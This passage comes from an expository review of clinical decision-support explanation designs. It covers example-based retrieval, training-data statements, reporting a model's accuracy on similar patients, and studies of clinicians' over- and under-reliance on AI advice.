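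Cai and colleagues studied clinicians using such controls. Their software, SMILY, takes a tissue image and retrieves similar images from past cases, about 15 at a time, with their diagnoses. It makes no prediction, and the images come from a pathology laboratory and public collections, not the network's training data. The study is therefore direct evidence of how clinicians adjust a measure of similarity, but only indirect evidence of how they judge an explanation.

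Pathologists could change a search by cropping the image to the part that mattered, selecting useful results, or moving a slider to ask for more or less of a feature, such as fused glands, which help in grading prostate cancer. When they selected results, SMILY averaged the embeddings of those images and searched for images close to that average.

To make the sliders, two pathologists marked which features appeared in 100 images. For each feature, a simple classifier then found the direction in the embedding that best separated images with the feature from images without it. If *q* is the embedding of the patient's image and *v* is that direction, moving the slider to 0.5 produces a new starting point for the search:

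q′ = q + 0.5v

The software then retrieves the neighbours of q′. About 20 marked images were enough to find nearly the same direction as the full set, so adding a slider does not take much labelling. In a separate test, pathologists who did not know which results came from the sliders rated how strongly the requested feature was present. Their ratings averaged 5.4 out of 7 with the slider and 2.6 without.

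Twelve pathologists then assessed six difficult images of prostate tissue, half of the images with SMILY and half with an ordinary grid of similar images. On a 7-point scale, they rated the images they found with SMILY as more useful for diagnosis (4.7 against 3.7) and the system as more capable (6.0 against 4.7). They trusted SMILY more, but their diagnoses were not significantly more accurate with it, which is a reason for caution. However, the study was too small to detect a subtle difference in accuracy.

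Pathologists also used the controls to investigate unexpected results, which the researchers had not planned. When SMILY returned images of a condition that a pathologist had not considered, the pathologist could not tell whether the results were wrong or pointed to something important. Some pathologists removed the part of the image that they thought had caused the error and searched again. If the odd results disappeared, that part was probably the cause.

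Other uses were riskier. Some pathologists felt reassured when each round of refinement returned more images with the diagnosis they had in mind. But selecting images of one cancer grade and asking for more like them will tend to return more of that grade, whether or not the patient has it. Cai and colleagues warn of this confirmation bias and suggest that the software could point out untried refinements or alert the user when a search turns up more evidence for another diagnosis.

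### Showing typical images

A simpler design selects examples by diagnosis instead of by similarity to the patient. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) showed physicians a chest X-ray, the AI's diagnosis, and four other X-rays in which physicians had confirmed that diagnosis. A doctor who trusts the labels can compare the patient's X-ray with the four and decide whether it shows the same condition, without knowing how a network measures similarity.

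The researchers tested this with 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists. Each read 12 X-rays: three with the confirmed images, three with a map of the regions that influenced the AI, three with the AI's diagnosis alone, and three with no AI. The AI diagnosed two-thirds of the X-rays correctly.

| What the physician saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
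| AI diagnosis and four confirmed images | 69% | 27% |
| AI diagnosis and map of regions | 65% | 25% |
| AI diagnosis alone | 64% | 27% |
| No AI | 45% | 24% |

When the AI was right, physicians were most accurate with the confirmed images, but the advantage over the diagnosis alone was small and uncertain (95% confidence intervals: 57% to 81% with the images, 51% to 76% with the diagnosis alone). The images made no difference when the AI was wrong. If we weight the two columns by how often the AI was right, physicians were correct about 55% of the time with the images, 52% with the diagnosis alone and 38% with no AI.

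All four images supported the AI's diagnosis, even when it was wrong. A physician could notice that the patient's X-ray didn't match them, but had no image of the correct condition to compare it with. Replacing two of the four with confirmed examples of the most likely alternative would make that comparison possible, although the study did not test this.

When the AI was wrong, physicians who saw its advice did about as well as those with no AI. Solomon and colleagues suggest that these physicians fell back on their own expertise, but accuracy alone cannot establish this. Physicians chose from 14 possible answers, and a wrong answer was scored the same whether it copied the AI's mistake or was a different one. The X-rays that the AI misread were also hard for people, who diagnosed only 24% of them correctly without help, so bad advice could not have lowered the score much.

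The images may be more useful as a reminder of what a condition looks like. When physicians had little confidence in their diagnosis, they were correct about 30% of the time with the images and 15% with the AI's diagnosis alone.

### Prototypes that the model itself uses

The AI did not use the four confirmed X-rays to make its diagnosis. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) tested a model that does use its examples to make predictions. It estimates how many weeks old a fetus is from an ultrasound image of the head, by comparing parts of the image with parts of images from its training data. The researchers call these parts of training images prototypes, although they are not whole typical cases.

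The model had 65 prototypes, too many to show. The researchers removed weak connections and trained it further, so that four prototypes accounted for 80% of its reasoning on average, up from 42%. Clinicians saw regions of the new image and the regions of training images that they resembled.

Nine sonographers and one obstetric doctor estimated the age of the fetus in 65 ultrasound images at each of three stages. They normally measure the head and look up the result on a growth chart, so judging age by eye was new to them.

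| Stage | What the clinician saw | Average error | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Image only | 23.5 days | 3.18 |
| 2 | Image and the model's estimate | 15.7 days | 3.33 |
| 3 | Image, estimate and prototypes | 14.3 days | 3.39 |

Seeing the model's estimate reduced the clinicians' error by about a third. Adding the prototypes made no significant difference to accuracy (p = 0.6), but confidence rose by a small, statistically significant amount. Everyone completed the stages in the same order, so practice may explain part of the drop in error or the rise in confidence. The model's average error was 9.4 days, lower than the clinicians' at any stage.

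Individual results varied widely around the average. When shown the prototypes, six participants became more accurate, two of them by 7.1 days, and four became less accurate, one by 4.6 days. Neither age nor experience predicted who would benefit. Participants who said afterwards that the explanations had helped tended to have improved, but a hospital cannot use an opinion formed after the test to decide who should see explanations.

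Participants' comments suggest why some of them did worse. One did not understand why the display included fetuses of completely different ages. Another found that a box sometimes marked the back of the head and sometimes the front, while the head in the new image was in a different position. A third lost interest in the model and stopped looking at its estimates. Participants may have struggled because the display compared textures and shapes, whereas sonographers work with measurements and anatomical landmarks.

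A sound explanation can still be hard to use. The prototypes accounted for most of the model's reasoning, but clinicians could not always see the resemblance that the model had used. They cannot check a resemblance if none of them can name what the two regions share. Lining up the images anatomically and naming the structure in each box might help.

### Reading time

The evidence on reading time is mixed and comes mostly from tools that search for similar scans. *Content-based image retrieval assists radiologists in diagnosing eye and orbital mass lesions* (2025) reports that image search cut radiologists' average time per case from 334 to 236 seconds when it replaced their usual reference tools, but raised it to 396 seconds when they used both.

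The time saved also depended on experience. Residents, who are still in training, took 276 seconds with image search alone, down from 417, while board-certified radiologists showed no significant change. In *Impact of a content-based image retrieval system* (2022), eight radiologists read chest scans 31% faster with a search tool. Their accuracy was 42% with the tool and 35% without it, but this difference was not statistically significant.

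Clinicians may need practice with a retrieval tool before it saves them time. *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT* (2025) reports that radiologists spent longer on research per case when the tool was introduced, but that this time tended to fall in later sessions. It also cites an earlier study in which the extra time per case fell from 34% in the first half of the cases to 7% in the second.

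Controls also add delay. In Cai and colleagues' study, pathologists typically took 15 seconds for each slider adjustment and 86 seconds for each search using examples they had selected. Those delays may be acceptable when diagnosing a difficult biopsy but not when a nurse is answering a sepsis alert. A sepsis display should therefore immediately show the count of outcomes and a few contrasting patients, and keep the controls hidden until the nurse clicks to open them.

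### Privacy and unavailable records

Researchers can avoid some privacy problems by using public data. Suresh and colleagues used a public collection of heartbeats, and Solomon and colleagues used a public collection of chest X-rays. Other data are more restricted. Under the consent forms in Nicolson and colleagues' study, for example, the researchers may not share the data.

A hospital that wants to display its own records should settle separately whether developers may train a model on a patient's record and whether staff who never treated the patient may see it. Viewing is harder to limit than training, because a clinical decision support system might show the same past patient to hundreds of clinicians.

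Designers can make patients harder to recognise by showing an age band instead of an exact age, and "second day after surgery" instead of a date. They can also leave out rare diagnoses. But the details that could identify a patient are often the ones a doctor needs. If the woman on the surgical ward had a rare bowel disease, a past patient with the same disease would be the most relevant comparison and the easiest to recognise.

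The screen could reveal less about individual patients by showing only a count, such as 7 of the 10 nearest patients had sepsis. Very small groups would still be a risk, because a count of one out of one discloses that patient's outcome to anyone who knows who the patient was. The software should therefore not report on groups below a minimum size. Showing only counts would also prevent the doctor from rejecting a poor comparison, which was the main reason to show individual patients.

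A hospital may not have the training records if it bought the model from a company that trained it elsewhere. If the company provides access to the model's embeddings, the software can search the hospital's own past patients for those whose embeddings are closest to the current patient's. Their outcomes may be more relevant to the ward than those of patients in another country. But the model was not trained on their records, so the screen should label them "similar past patients at this hospital" and not present them as the basis of the prediction.

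This substitution isn't possible with a model like Nicolson and colleagues', because its explanations consist of pieces of its training images. Any hospital that uses the explanations has to receive those pieces too. A designer considering such a model therefore needs to get permission, before training begins, to distribute the images.

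## Describing the training data and the model's record on similar patients

A hospital that cannot show clinicians individual past patients can still describe those patients as a group and report how often the model has been right about patients like the current one. Users rarely have either kind of information. In interviews for *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (2023), people who used machine-learning systems for work did not know which data the developers had used to train the systems.

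A designer can give clinicians these facts before they first use the system, beside each prediction, or on a separate page that they can open for more detail. The amount of detail should fit the time available, since a nurse answering an alert has only seconds and a doctor in a training session may have half an hour.

### A data statement for the sepsis warning

The page that clinicians open on request is the best one to write first, because the designer can shorten it for the other two. For the software that flagged the woman on the surgical ward, the page might read as follows, with invented figures.

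| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Whose records did the model learn from? | 24,000 adult admissions to three university hospitals, 2017 to 2022. This hospital was not one of them. |
| Whom did the developers leave out? | Patients receiving comfort care only, and anyone who stayed less than 12 hours. |
| How many had sepsis? | Half, compared with about 5 in 100 on this ward. The software corrects the risk score for this difference, but not the list of similar patients. |
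| Who decided that a patient had sepsis? | A computer rule: antibiotics and a culture sample close together, plus signs of organ failure. No doctor reviewed the cases. |
| What does the model not use? | Examination findings, written notes, the source of infection, and treatment already given. |
| How many patients had bowel surgery? | 1,300, of whom 400 were 70 or older. |
| When did the developers last retrain the model? | March 2025. |

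The answer about sepsis cases has to mention the correction, or a doctor might mentally reduce a score that the software had already reduced.

The question-and-answer format comes from *Data-Centric Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2021). The researchers started from datasheets, a standard form developers use to document datasets for each other, and rewrote the contents for ordinary users. Their version had five headings: data collection, demographics, recommended uses, potential issues and general information. In a first study, 17 people, mostly from outside machine learning, looked at a prototype and rated each item. Participants liked being able to go straight to the questions that interested them. They understood the entries on who created, funded and maintained the dataset but found them of little use, so the researchers removed all three.

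A hospital should probably keep the entry on maintenance. Practitioners in earlier interviews wanted to know how recent a model was, and a change in treatment or laboratory equipment can make an old model unreliable.

In a second study, 27 people read descriptions of the training data for four imaginary systems. Two descriptions contained obvious problems, such as small samples and lopsided demographics, and two described fairly balanced data. On a trust scale from 6 to 42, the median was 26.5 for the systems with problems and 31 for the other two. Ratings did not differ significantly between people with and without training in machine learning, which suggests that readers need no technical background to respond to such descriptions.

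However, the study always used the bail and facial expression systems as its examples of problematic training data, and the university admissions and speech recognition systems as its examples of balanced data. People may trust a computer less with bail decisions whatever data it was trained on. The study also had no group that saw no description, so its results cannot show what the descriptions added.

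The interviews give better guidance on what to include. Eighteen of the 27 participants named demographics as the most influential part, often because a bar chart let them see an imbalance at once. Sixteen said that information about errors in the data affected their confidence, and 14 singled out how the data had been collected, including the sample size. Five said they trusted the systems more simply because a description existed. That reaction is a hazard in a hospital, because a description could reassure doctors who haven't read it, even if it openly reports that the data are poor.

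### How much detail

A longer description has a similar effect. Anik and Bunt (2026), in *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, compared summary and detailed versions of the same content, and tested whether it helped to show the content only on request. The detailed versions raised participants' trust and their sense of understanding, and participants preferred them even though they took more mental effort. Showing the content on request did not reliably reduce that effort, but participants felt they learned more.

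In a companion paper, *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI*, Anik and Bunt (2026) are wary of this apparent success. The 32 participants made no real decisions, and the researchers had no good measure of how much the participants had understood. Some read only parts of the detailed description, which may have let them find support for their first impression. People can also feel well informed after reading a long description even if they missed its most important information.

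This is a reason to highlight that line for the reader. The woman's doctor needs to know that the model ignores her examination of the abdomen, and can do without the information about patients on comfort care. The software already has the patient's age, ward and operation, so it could put the most relevant answers first and leave the rest in a fixed order below.

Anik and Bunt also suggest labelling an explanation with what it cannot do. On the sepsis page, the label might read, "This page can help you judge whether the data cover patients like yours, but not whether this prediction is right." They recommend offering a next step too, such as inspecting part of the data or reporting a concern.

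### Before first use

For *"Hello AI"* (2019), Cai, Winter and colleagues interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after they used an AI system for grading prostate cancer. Besides the reasons for individual predictions, the pathologists wanted to know from the start about the system's general strengths and weaknesses, what its developers had designed it to optimise, and its "point of view", such as whether it tended to grade more severely than they did. Pathologists learn a colleague's habits over a few months of working together, but they have no such history with a new system.

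Clinicians can get some of this information by exploring training examples along with the model's results on them. In *Interactive Example-based Explanations to Improve Health Professionals’ Onboarding with AI*, Lee, Ng and colleagues (2024) built a tool for this, meant for therapists who assess stroke survivors' movements. Their neural network judges videos of a patient raising a hand to the mouth as if drinking. In preliminary interviews, ten therapists ranked examples slightly ahead of counterfactuals and feature attributions as explanations for getting to know the system. The therapists also wanted benchmarks on what condition the similar patients were in, how far therapists had agreed about them, and how well the AI matched the therapists' scores.

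The tool shows a map of the training videos and marks the five nearest neighbours of a new video. When a therapist points at a neighbour, the tool displays those benchmarks. Sixteen therapists assessed patients using the system with and without the tool. Both versions showed feature attributions, and in each the AI was right about four of eight cases.

The therapists' final decisions were right 89.6% of the time with the tool and 88.9% without it, a difference of about one decision in 140. (The paper's discussion gives a gain of 2.7 points, which does not match its table.) The tool did better on another measure: when the AI was wrong, seeing its advice lowered the therapists' performance score by 7 points with the tool and 11 without. But their scores before seeing any advice also differed, at 86 and 79 respectively, so the two groups of cases may not have been equally hard. The therapists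 were faster with the tool, taking 45 seconds per assessment instead of 60, but some found its interactive parts confusing.

The data also limit what users could learn from the nearest neighbours. All 300 videos came from 15 stroke survivors, who each did the exercise ten times with each arm, so the five nearest neighbours could all be attempts by one person. A display like this should show how many patients the neighbours come from, as well as how many recordings.

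Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested different introductions on 418 members of the UK public, a much larger group. Participants judged 15 AI assessments of skin lesions. For each, they saw the AI's melanoma score, a map of the pixels that influenced it, and a reliability score based on how consistently the model treated the lesion and similar training images. They then rated their trust in the assessment and estimated its accuracy.

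One group saw no example assessments beforehand. Three other groups saw two examples, which were both confident, both unconfident, or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the AI's answer a great deal, even though the lesion was the same.

Showing confident rather than unconfident examples made no difference to how well people's ratings matched the AI's real performance. Learning about the weakness made some difference compared with seeing no examples, but only in the ratings of individual lesions, not in a general questionnaire about trust in the system. After adjustment for participants' backgrounds, the difference was significant for three of six measures of the AI's performance when people rated their trust, and for four of six when they estimated accuracy. Ventura and colleagues call the differences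 inconsistent.

Participants did not become better calibrated over the 15 lesions. They never found out which assessments were correct, so they had little to learn from. The set of lesions each participant saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well their trust was calibrated, and the introduction explained about 3%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that experience with the AI matters more than instructions. However, part of the 31% probably comes from how calibration is calculated. If everyone rated their trust at 70%, they would be 10 points off for a set in which the AI was 80% accurate and 30 points off for one in which it was 40% accurate, even if they noticed no difference in its accuracy. The set of lesions explained only 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

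An introduction to the sepsis software could combine what these studies tried separately. For each of a dozen past patients, clinicians would commit to a judgement, see the model's score and then learn what happened. Some cases would show a known weakness of the model, such as treating a fast heart rate caused by pain after surgery as a sign of sepsis. Nobody has tested this exact combination with clinicians.

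### On the screen: how the model has done on similar patients

A bedside display has room for perhaps two lines of the data statement, such as "Learned from three other hospitals. Does not use examination findings, notes or treatment already given." It could also show the model's record on similar patients, one of the few items that all six paediatricians in Schoonderwoerd and colleagues' study considered important. To calculate this record, designers must decide how the software will select past patients who resemble the current one, compare the model's predictions with what happened to them, and report how often the model was right.

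To decide which patients count as similar, the software can take the patient's 40 nearest neighbours. This tailors the group to the patient but again relies on a measure of similarity that the doctor can't see. Alternatively, the designer can define groups in advance and describe them in words, such as "patients over 65 in the first three days after abdominal surgery". A doctor can then see whether her patient belongs in the group and whether the description leaves out something important.

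A third method is to find the kinds of patient on whom the model tends to fail. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) did this for a model that predicts whether a person in California earns more than $80,000 a year. They marked each person in the training data according to whether the model had been right, then trained a decision tree to separate the successes from the failures. A decision tree uses a series of simple questions, such as whether someone works more than 40 hours a week, to group people who give the same answers. The share of correct predictions in a group is the model's record on "similar individuals". The researchers' best tree correctly classified the model's predictions as right or wrong only 66% of the time, so even this method gives a rough guide.

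**Which predictions to count.** The software should count only predictions for patients who were not in the training data, preferably from the hospital where the doctor works. It should restart the count whenever the developers retrain the model. The income model was right about 90% of the people it had trained on and 80% of new people, so a record based on training examples would have overstated the model's accuracy by about ten percentage points.

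It also has to count the right kind of success. Suppose that the software finds 40 similar patients:

| | Developed sepsis | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flagged as high risk | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Model did not flag | 2 | 26 | 28 |

The model was right about 30 of the 40 patients (4 + 26), or 75%. But it has flagged the woman on the surgical ward, and only 4 of the 12 similar patients it flagged developed sepsis. A doctor who reads "75% correct for similar patients" could easily think this alert has a 75% chance of being right, when a better estimate from these patients is 33%. The screen should therefore show the figure for flagged patients when there is an alert and for unflagged patients when there is none.

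Even that figure can mislead once the system is in use. If an alert prompts a doctor to give antibiotics and the patient never develops sepsis, the record will count a useful warning as a false alarm.

**How large the group is.** A small group can make a good model look bad by chance, or a bad one look good. The Wilson interval is a common way to show this uncertainty. It gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the count:

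[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of patients, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 30 correct out of 40, the interval is (0.798 ± 0.143) / 1.096, or about 60% to 86%.

| Correct predictions | Share | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 75% | 30% to 95% |
| 30 of 40 | 75% | 60% to 86% |
| 300 of 400 | 75% | 71% to 79% |

If the model is right about 80% of all patients, 30 out of 40 is no evidence that it does worse on patients like this one, though 300 out of 400 would be good reason to think so. For the 4 correct alerts out of 12, the interval runs from 14% to 61%, which is wide enough to include even the 60% risk shown on the screen.

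Designers can adjust a small group's result towards the model's overall accuracy instead of widening the group, which would bring in less similar patients. For example, if the model is correct for 80% of patients overall, the software could add 20 imaginary patients to each group and count 16 of them as correct predictions. A group with 1 correct out of 4 would then show (1 + 16) / (4 + 20) = 71% instead of 25%, while a group with 30 out of 40 would show 77% instead of 75%. Designers choose how many imaginary patients to add. A higher number makes the percentages more stable but also hides small groups on whom the model fails, so the screen should still show the actual count.

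### Whether the record helps people decide

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026) recommends this kind of information to designers of clinical decision support systems. It cites a 272-participant experiment on five ways of communicating an AI's performance. According to the article, reporting the AI's performance on similar past cases improved decisions, but stating its overall accuracy did not.

The experiment appears to be the one Behzad and colleagues had already described, since the design and the number of participants match and the two papers share four authors. The researchers recruited US adults online, not clinicians, to guess whether strangers earned more than $80,000. The participants, who were 37 years old on average, each made 10 practice guesses and 40 that counted towards a bonus, and learned after every guess whether it was correct. The AI was right about 80% of the time.

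The table gives the average share of correct guesses. It also compares each group's odds of following the AI's advice with the odds for people who saw only that advice. An odds ratio of 2 means that the group's odds were twice as high.

| What participants saw | Correct guesses | Odds ratio, right advice | Odds ratio, wrong advice with a high rating | Odds ratio, wrong advice with a low rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
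| No AI | 78.0% | | | |
| Advice only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Advice and "80% accurate" | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Advice and the AI's confidence | 82.5% | 2.1 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Advice and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% | 2.2 | 1.9 | 0.6 |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. They also scored slightly above the 80% they would have got by following the AI every time. The overall accuracy figure was the same for every guess, so it could not help anyone decide which advice to reject.

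The two groups scored almost the same, so the results do not show that a record on similar cases is better than a confidence score, although the 2026 article's title gives that impression. A confidence score is also easier to produce. The income model's confidence, for example, was the average of the estimates from its many small decision trees.

In the original data, people who saw the record were more likely to follow wrong but confident advice than people who saw the advice alone, although the article says the record was especially valuable in such cases. They were less likely to follow it than people who saw confidence scores, but that difference was not significant. For four of the AI's eight mistakes, the researchers had deliberately chosen cases in which both the record and the confidence score were misleadingly high, and high figures persuaded people whether or not they were deserved.

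A record on similar patients helps when it is accurate and does harm when it is not, so the size of the group and the choice of what to count are important. We don't know whether clinicians would respond in the same way. They know far more about sepsis than most people know about strangers' incomes, but they would rarely get immediate feedback on their decisions. The 2026 article suggests that people learn how far to trust an AI through exposure to it, because participants made better decisions without reporting that they understood it better. The experiment could not test this, since all the groups had the same practice and feedback.

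### On request: where the patient stands in the data

A clinician who opens the full data statement may want to see how her patient compares with the people in the training data. *Directive Explanations for Monitoring the Risk of Diabetes Onset* (2023) describes a dashboard that shows this for a model trained on records from five Slovenian primary care institutions. For each measurement a patient could change, such as waist size or blood sugar, a chart shows how the values are spread across all the patients and marks the current patient's value. Colours show whether that value is within the recommended range.

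Of 45 health professionals who tried the dashboard online, 35 rated these charts "always useful", more than gave that rating to any other part, including feature attributions and counterfactual advice. But only 33 answered correctly when asked to compare a patient with others, while at least 41 answered each of the other tasks correctly. In an earlier round with 11 health professionals, five got a similar question wrong, and one asked what the peak of a curve meant.

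Participants liked the charts more than they understood them, and their explanations suggest why. Most used the colours to compare the patient's values with the recommended ranges, which requires medical knowledge but no training data. A designer who wants clinicians to notice gaps in the data should state them in words next to the chart, for example, "Only 12 of 24,000 patients were older than this one."

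Charts of single measurements can also hide gaps in the training data. The data may include many patients aged 95 and many with a lactate of 4, but none with both. The software should therefore also show how many training patients match the current patient on the few characteristics that matter most.

Clinicians who look closely at the data will sometimes find mistakes. Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2025), in *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts*, asked 74 doctors, nurses and other health professionals to improve the training data of a diabetes model. The data covered only women and contained many zeros in place of measurements. Half of the participants chose which variables to keep and what range of values to allow, while the other half could only accept or decline automatic corrections. After ten minutes, 84% of the first group had made the model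 more accurate, compared with 67% of the second.

Health professionals can evidently use their knowledge of the data. But they were trying to raise a single accuracy score, and removing patients with extreme values may raise it by leaving out the people who are hardest to predict. In a hospital, it would be safer to give clinicians a button for reporting suspicious entries and have the developers test any change before retraining the model.

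### What regulators require

Several regulators have asked developers to disclose some of this information. Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to give the organisations that use them instructions stating each system's accuracy and foreseeable risks. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover the system's performance on specific groups of people and relevant facts about the training data. Under the original timetable, these duties apply to AI in regulated medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them further.

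US certification rules for electronic health record software went into more detail. The version published in January 2024 lists "source attributes" that developers must make available for the predictive tools they supply. These include the criteria for including patients in the training data or excluding them, how well the data represent different demographic groups, and how relevant the data are to the place where clinicians will use the tool. In December 2025, the US health department proposed removing these requirements.

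The Food and Drug Administration's nonbinding guidance on decision support software explains when such software can avoid regulation as a medical device. This depends partly on whether clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation for themselves. The 2022 version recommended describing the data well enough for clinicians to judge whether it represents their own patients. It also classed software that raises an alarm for sepsis as a device, so describing the data well would not have exempted it. The agency revised the guidance in January 2026.

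A developer could satisfy any of these texts with a document that the hospital files away. The screen's designer still decides whether the doctor on the surgical ward learns that the model does not use her examination findings.

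## Reducing over-reliance when the prediction is wrong

A doctor who knows that the model does not use her examination findings may still follow it when it is wrong. In several experiments with clinicians, explanations made wrong advice more persuasive or did little to reduce its influence, although in principle they should help clinicians spot a wrong prediction by showing the bad reason behind it.

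### How explanations affect the response to wrong advice

Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan (2015), in *The Role of Explanations on Trust and Reliance*, gave clinicians a mock-up clinical decision support system for balance disorders, in which none of them specialised. The paper describes eight participants but gives results for seven. The clinicians entered the findings of up to eight invented patients and accepted or rejected the system's diagnosis. Half of the diagnoses were wrong, but each wrong diagnosis shared some symptoms or test results with the right one. Four clinicians saw a full explanation, which listed the medical history, symptoms and examination results behind the diagnosis. The other three saw only the examination results.

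| | Full explanation | Examination results only |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a wrong diagnosis | 11 of 15 | 7 of 12 |
| Rejected a right diagnosis | 1 of 13 | 3 of 12 |
| Decided correctly overall | 16 of 28 | 14 of 24 |

Both groups were correct slightly more than half the time, but those with the full explanation made more of their mistakes by accepting bad advice. With only seven participants, three of whom accepted every diagnosis they saw, the difference could easily be due to chance.

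The clinicians' comments are more informative than the counts because they show that clinicians guessed what the system knew from the length of its list of findings. One who saw the full explanation said "I guess this thing knows more than me" and accepted a wrong diagnosis. Another took the list as proof that the system matched patients against the latest medical research. Those who saw only examination results assumed that the system ignored the patient's history, and trusted it less. There was no working system, because the researchers had written all the diagnoses and explanations in advance.

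An explanation can influence people even if they dislike it. In Panigutti and colleagues' experiment on heart attack risk, the median weight of advice, a measure of how far people move their estimates toward the advice, was 0.31 with an explanation and 0 without. Most of the participants, who included 20 nurses, found the explanation unsatisfying, and it did not significantly raise their stated trust. One doctor said it made the decision "a lengthy and arduous process". All the advice in the experiment was right, so it did not test whether explanations make people rely more on wrong predictions.

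Jabbour and colleagues tested how biased AI predictions affect clinicians' diagnoses in a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023. They asked 457 hospital clinicians in the United States whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing to fail. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from deliberately biased models, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw which regions of the chest X-ray had supposedly influenced the model. Without AI, clinicians were correct 73.0% of the time. The table shows how much their accuracy changed with AI, in percentage points.

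| | Prediction alone | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased models lowered clinicians' performance by 11 points. Explanations recovered about two of those points, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

Jacobs and colleagues (2021) asked 220 clinicians to select antidepressants for invented patients. Recommendations did not significantly improve the clinicians' choices, judged against a consensus of specialists. When a recommendation was wrong and came with a brief, easily understood explanation, clinicians chose significantly worse than they did on their own. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* calls this problem the "white box paradox". Showing the model's reasoning is meant to protect users, but a persuasive explanation of wrong advice can lead them to trust it.

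### The public and physicians compared

Language models can produce a fluent argument for almost any diagnosis. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared such arguments with other explanations in two experiments, one with 623 members of the public and one with 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026.

Members of the public judged whether the mole in each of 12 photographs was a melanoma or harmless. The AI was wrong about two of them. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence, and three of the four groups also saw an explanation. One group's explanation showed similar images, all with the same label as the prediction. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, once people had the AI's help.

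| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All 12 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Highlighted regions | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Language model's explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The explanations that helped most when the AI was right did the most harm when it was wrong. The language model's explanation had a net benefit because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. Compared with showing the prediction alone, it added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong, so it would do more harm than good if the AI's accuracy fell below 6.5 / (4.8 + 6.5), or about 58%. This calculation assumes that people would respond the same way to a less accurate AI, and it treats all mistakes as equal, although missing a melanoma is much worse than sending someone with a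 harmless mole to a doctor.

The physicians had the harder task of naming the disease in a photograph without a list of possible answers. Without AI, their first answer was right 11.5% of the time, and the AI's help raised this by 21.5 points. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed, and Xu and colleagues conclude that medical expertise protected them from its errors.

However, the accuracy of physicians who are right 11.5% of the time cannot fall much. Accuracy also does not show how many physicians replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's, since both are wrong.

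To check whether expertise mattered, the researchers gave the same task to 320 medical students. More of the students were "deferential", meaning that they never gave a correct answer when the AI was wrong. But this measure partly reflects skill. If the AI was wrong on two images, someone who ignored it and answered 11.5% of such images correctly would still miss both 78% of the time (0.885²) and count as deferential.

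In an MIT news article about the study, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe says that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. Physicians gained 8.1 points more from the prediction alone than from the language model's explanation, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.27). The written explanations had one benefit for physicians, whose confidence matched their accuracy better with the explanations than without AI, even when the prediction was wrong.

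### When rejecting right advice does more harm

Clinicians can also lose accuracy by rejecting correct advice. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, asked 125 people to look for bleeding in 50 head scans. They read every scan three times in separate sessions, once without AI, once with its prediction, and once with the prediction and annotations on the scan. Rejecting correct advice lowered their performance more than following wrong advice did, and they tended to reject it when they were uncertain. The annotations reduced this under-reliance.

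A trial published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026 included 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians, and the AI was right in 80% of cases (Yesil, 2026, *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*). Correct AI advice with annotations raised the odds of a correct answer by 84% compared with no AI. This figure excludes cases where the AI was wrong and combines the effect of the annotations with that of the prediction, so it overstates what explanations alone would achieve in practice.

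The 80% accuracy also helps explain the main result. With 40 right predictions and 10 wrong ones, rejecting a fifth of the right advice causes eight mistakes, and following half of the wrong advice causes five. Under-reliance can therefore cause more mistakes than over-reliance, even when clinicians are much better at recognising good advice than bad.

The balance between over-reliance and under-reliance is different for sepsis alerts because most of them may be false. Suppose the software flags 12 patients and four of them develop sepsis. A doctor who ignores one of the four correct alerts and acts on half of the eight false ones misses one case and treats or tests four patients needlessly. Most of her mistakes come from over-reliance, but the missed case may matter more than the four needless treatments or tests combined. A designer therefore has to consider both how often alerts are correct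 and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

Other studies of images also favour explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists were significantly more accurate with explanations than with predictions alone, whatever their experience. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, counted 34 studies that measured the effect on clinicians' decisions. The effect was positive in 23, mixed in six, absent in four and negative in one. But only six studies measured safety, and the effect was positive in two, negative in two, mixed in one and absent in one. We can therefore learn little from most of the favourable evidence about what happens when the AI is dangerously wrong.

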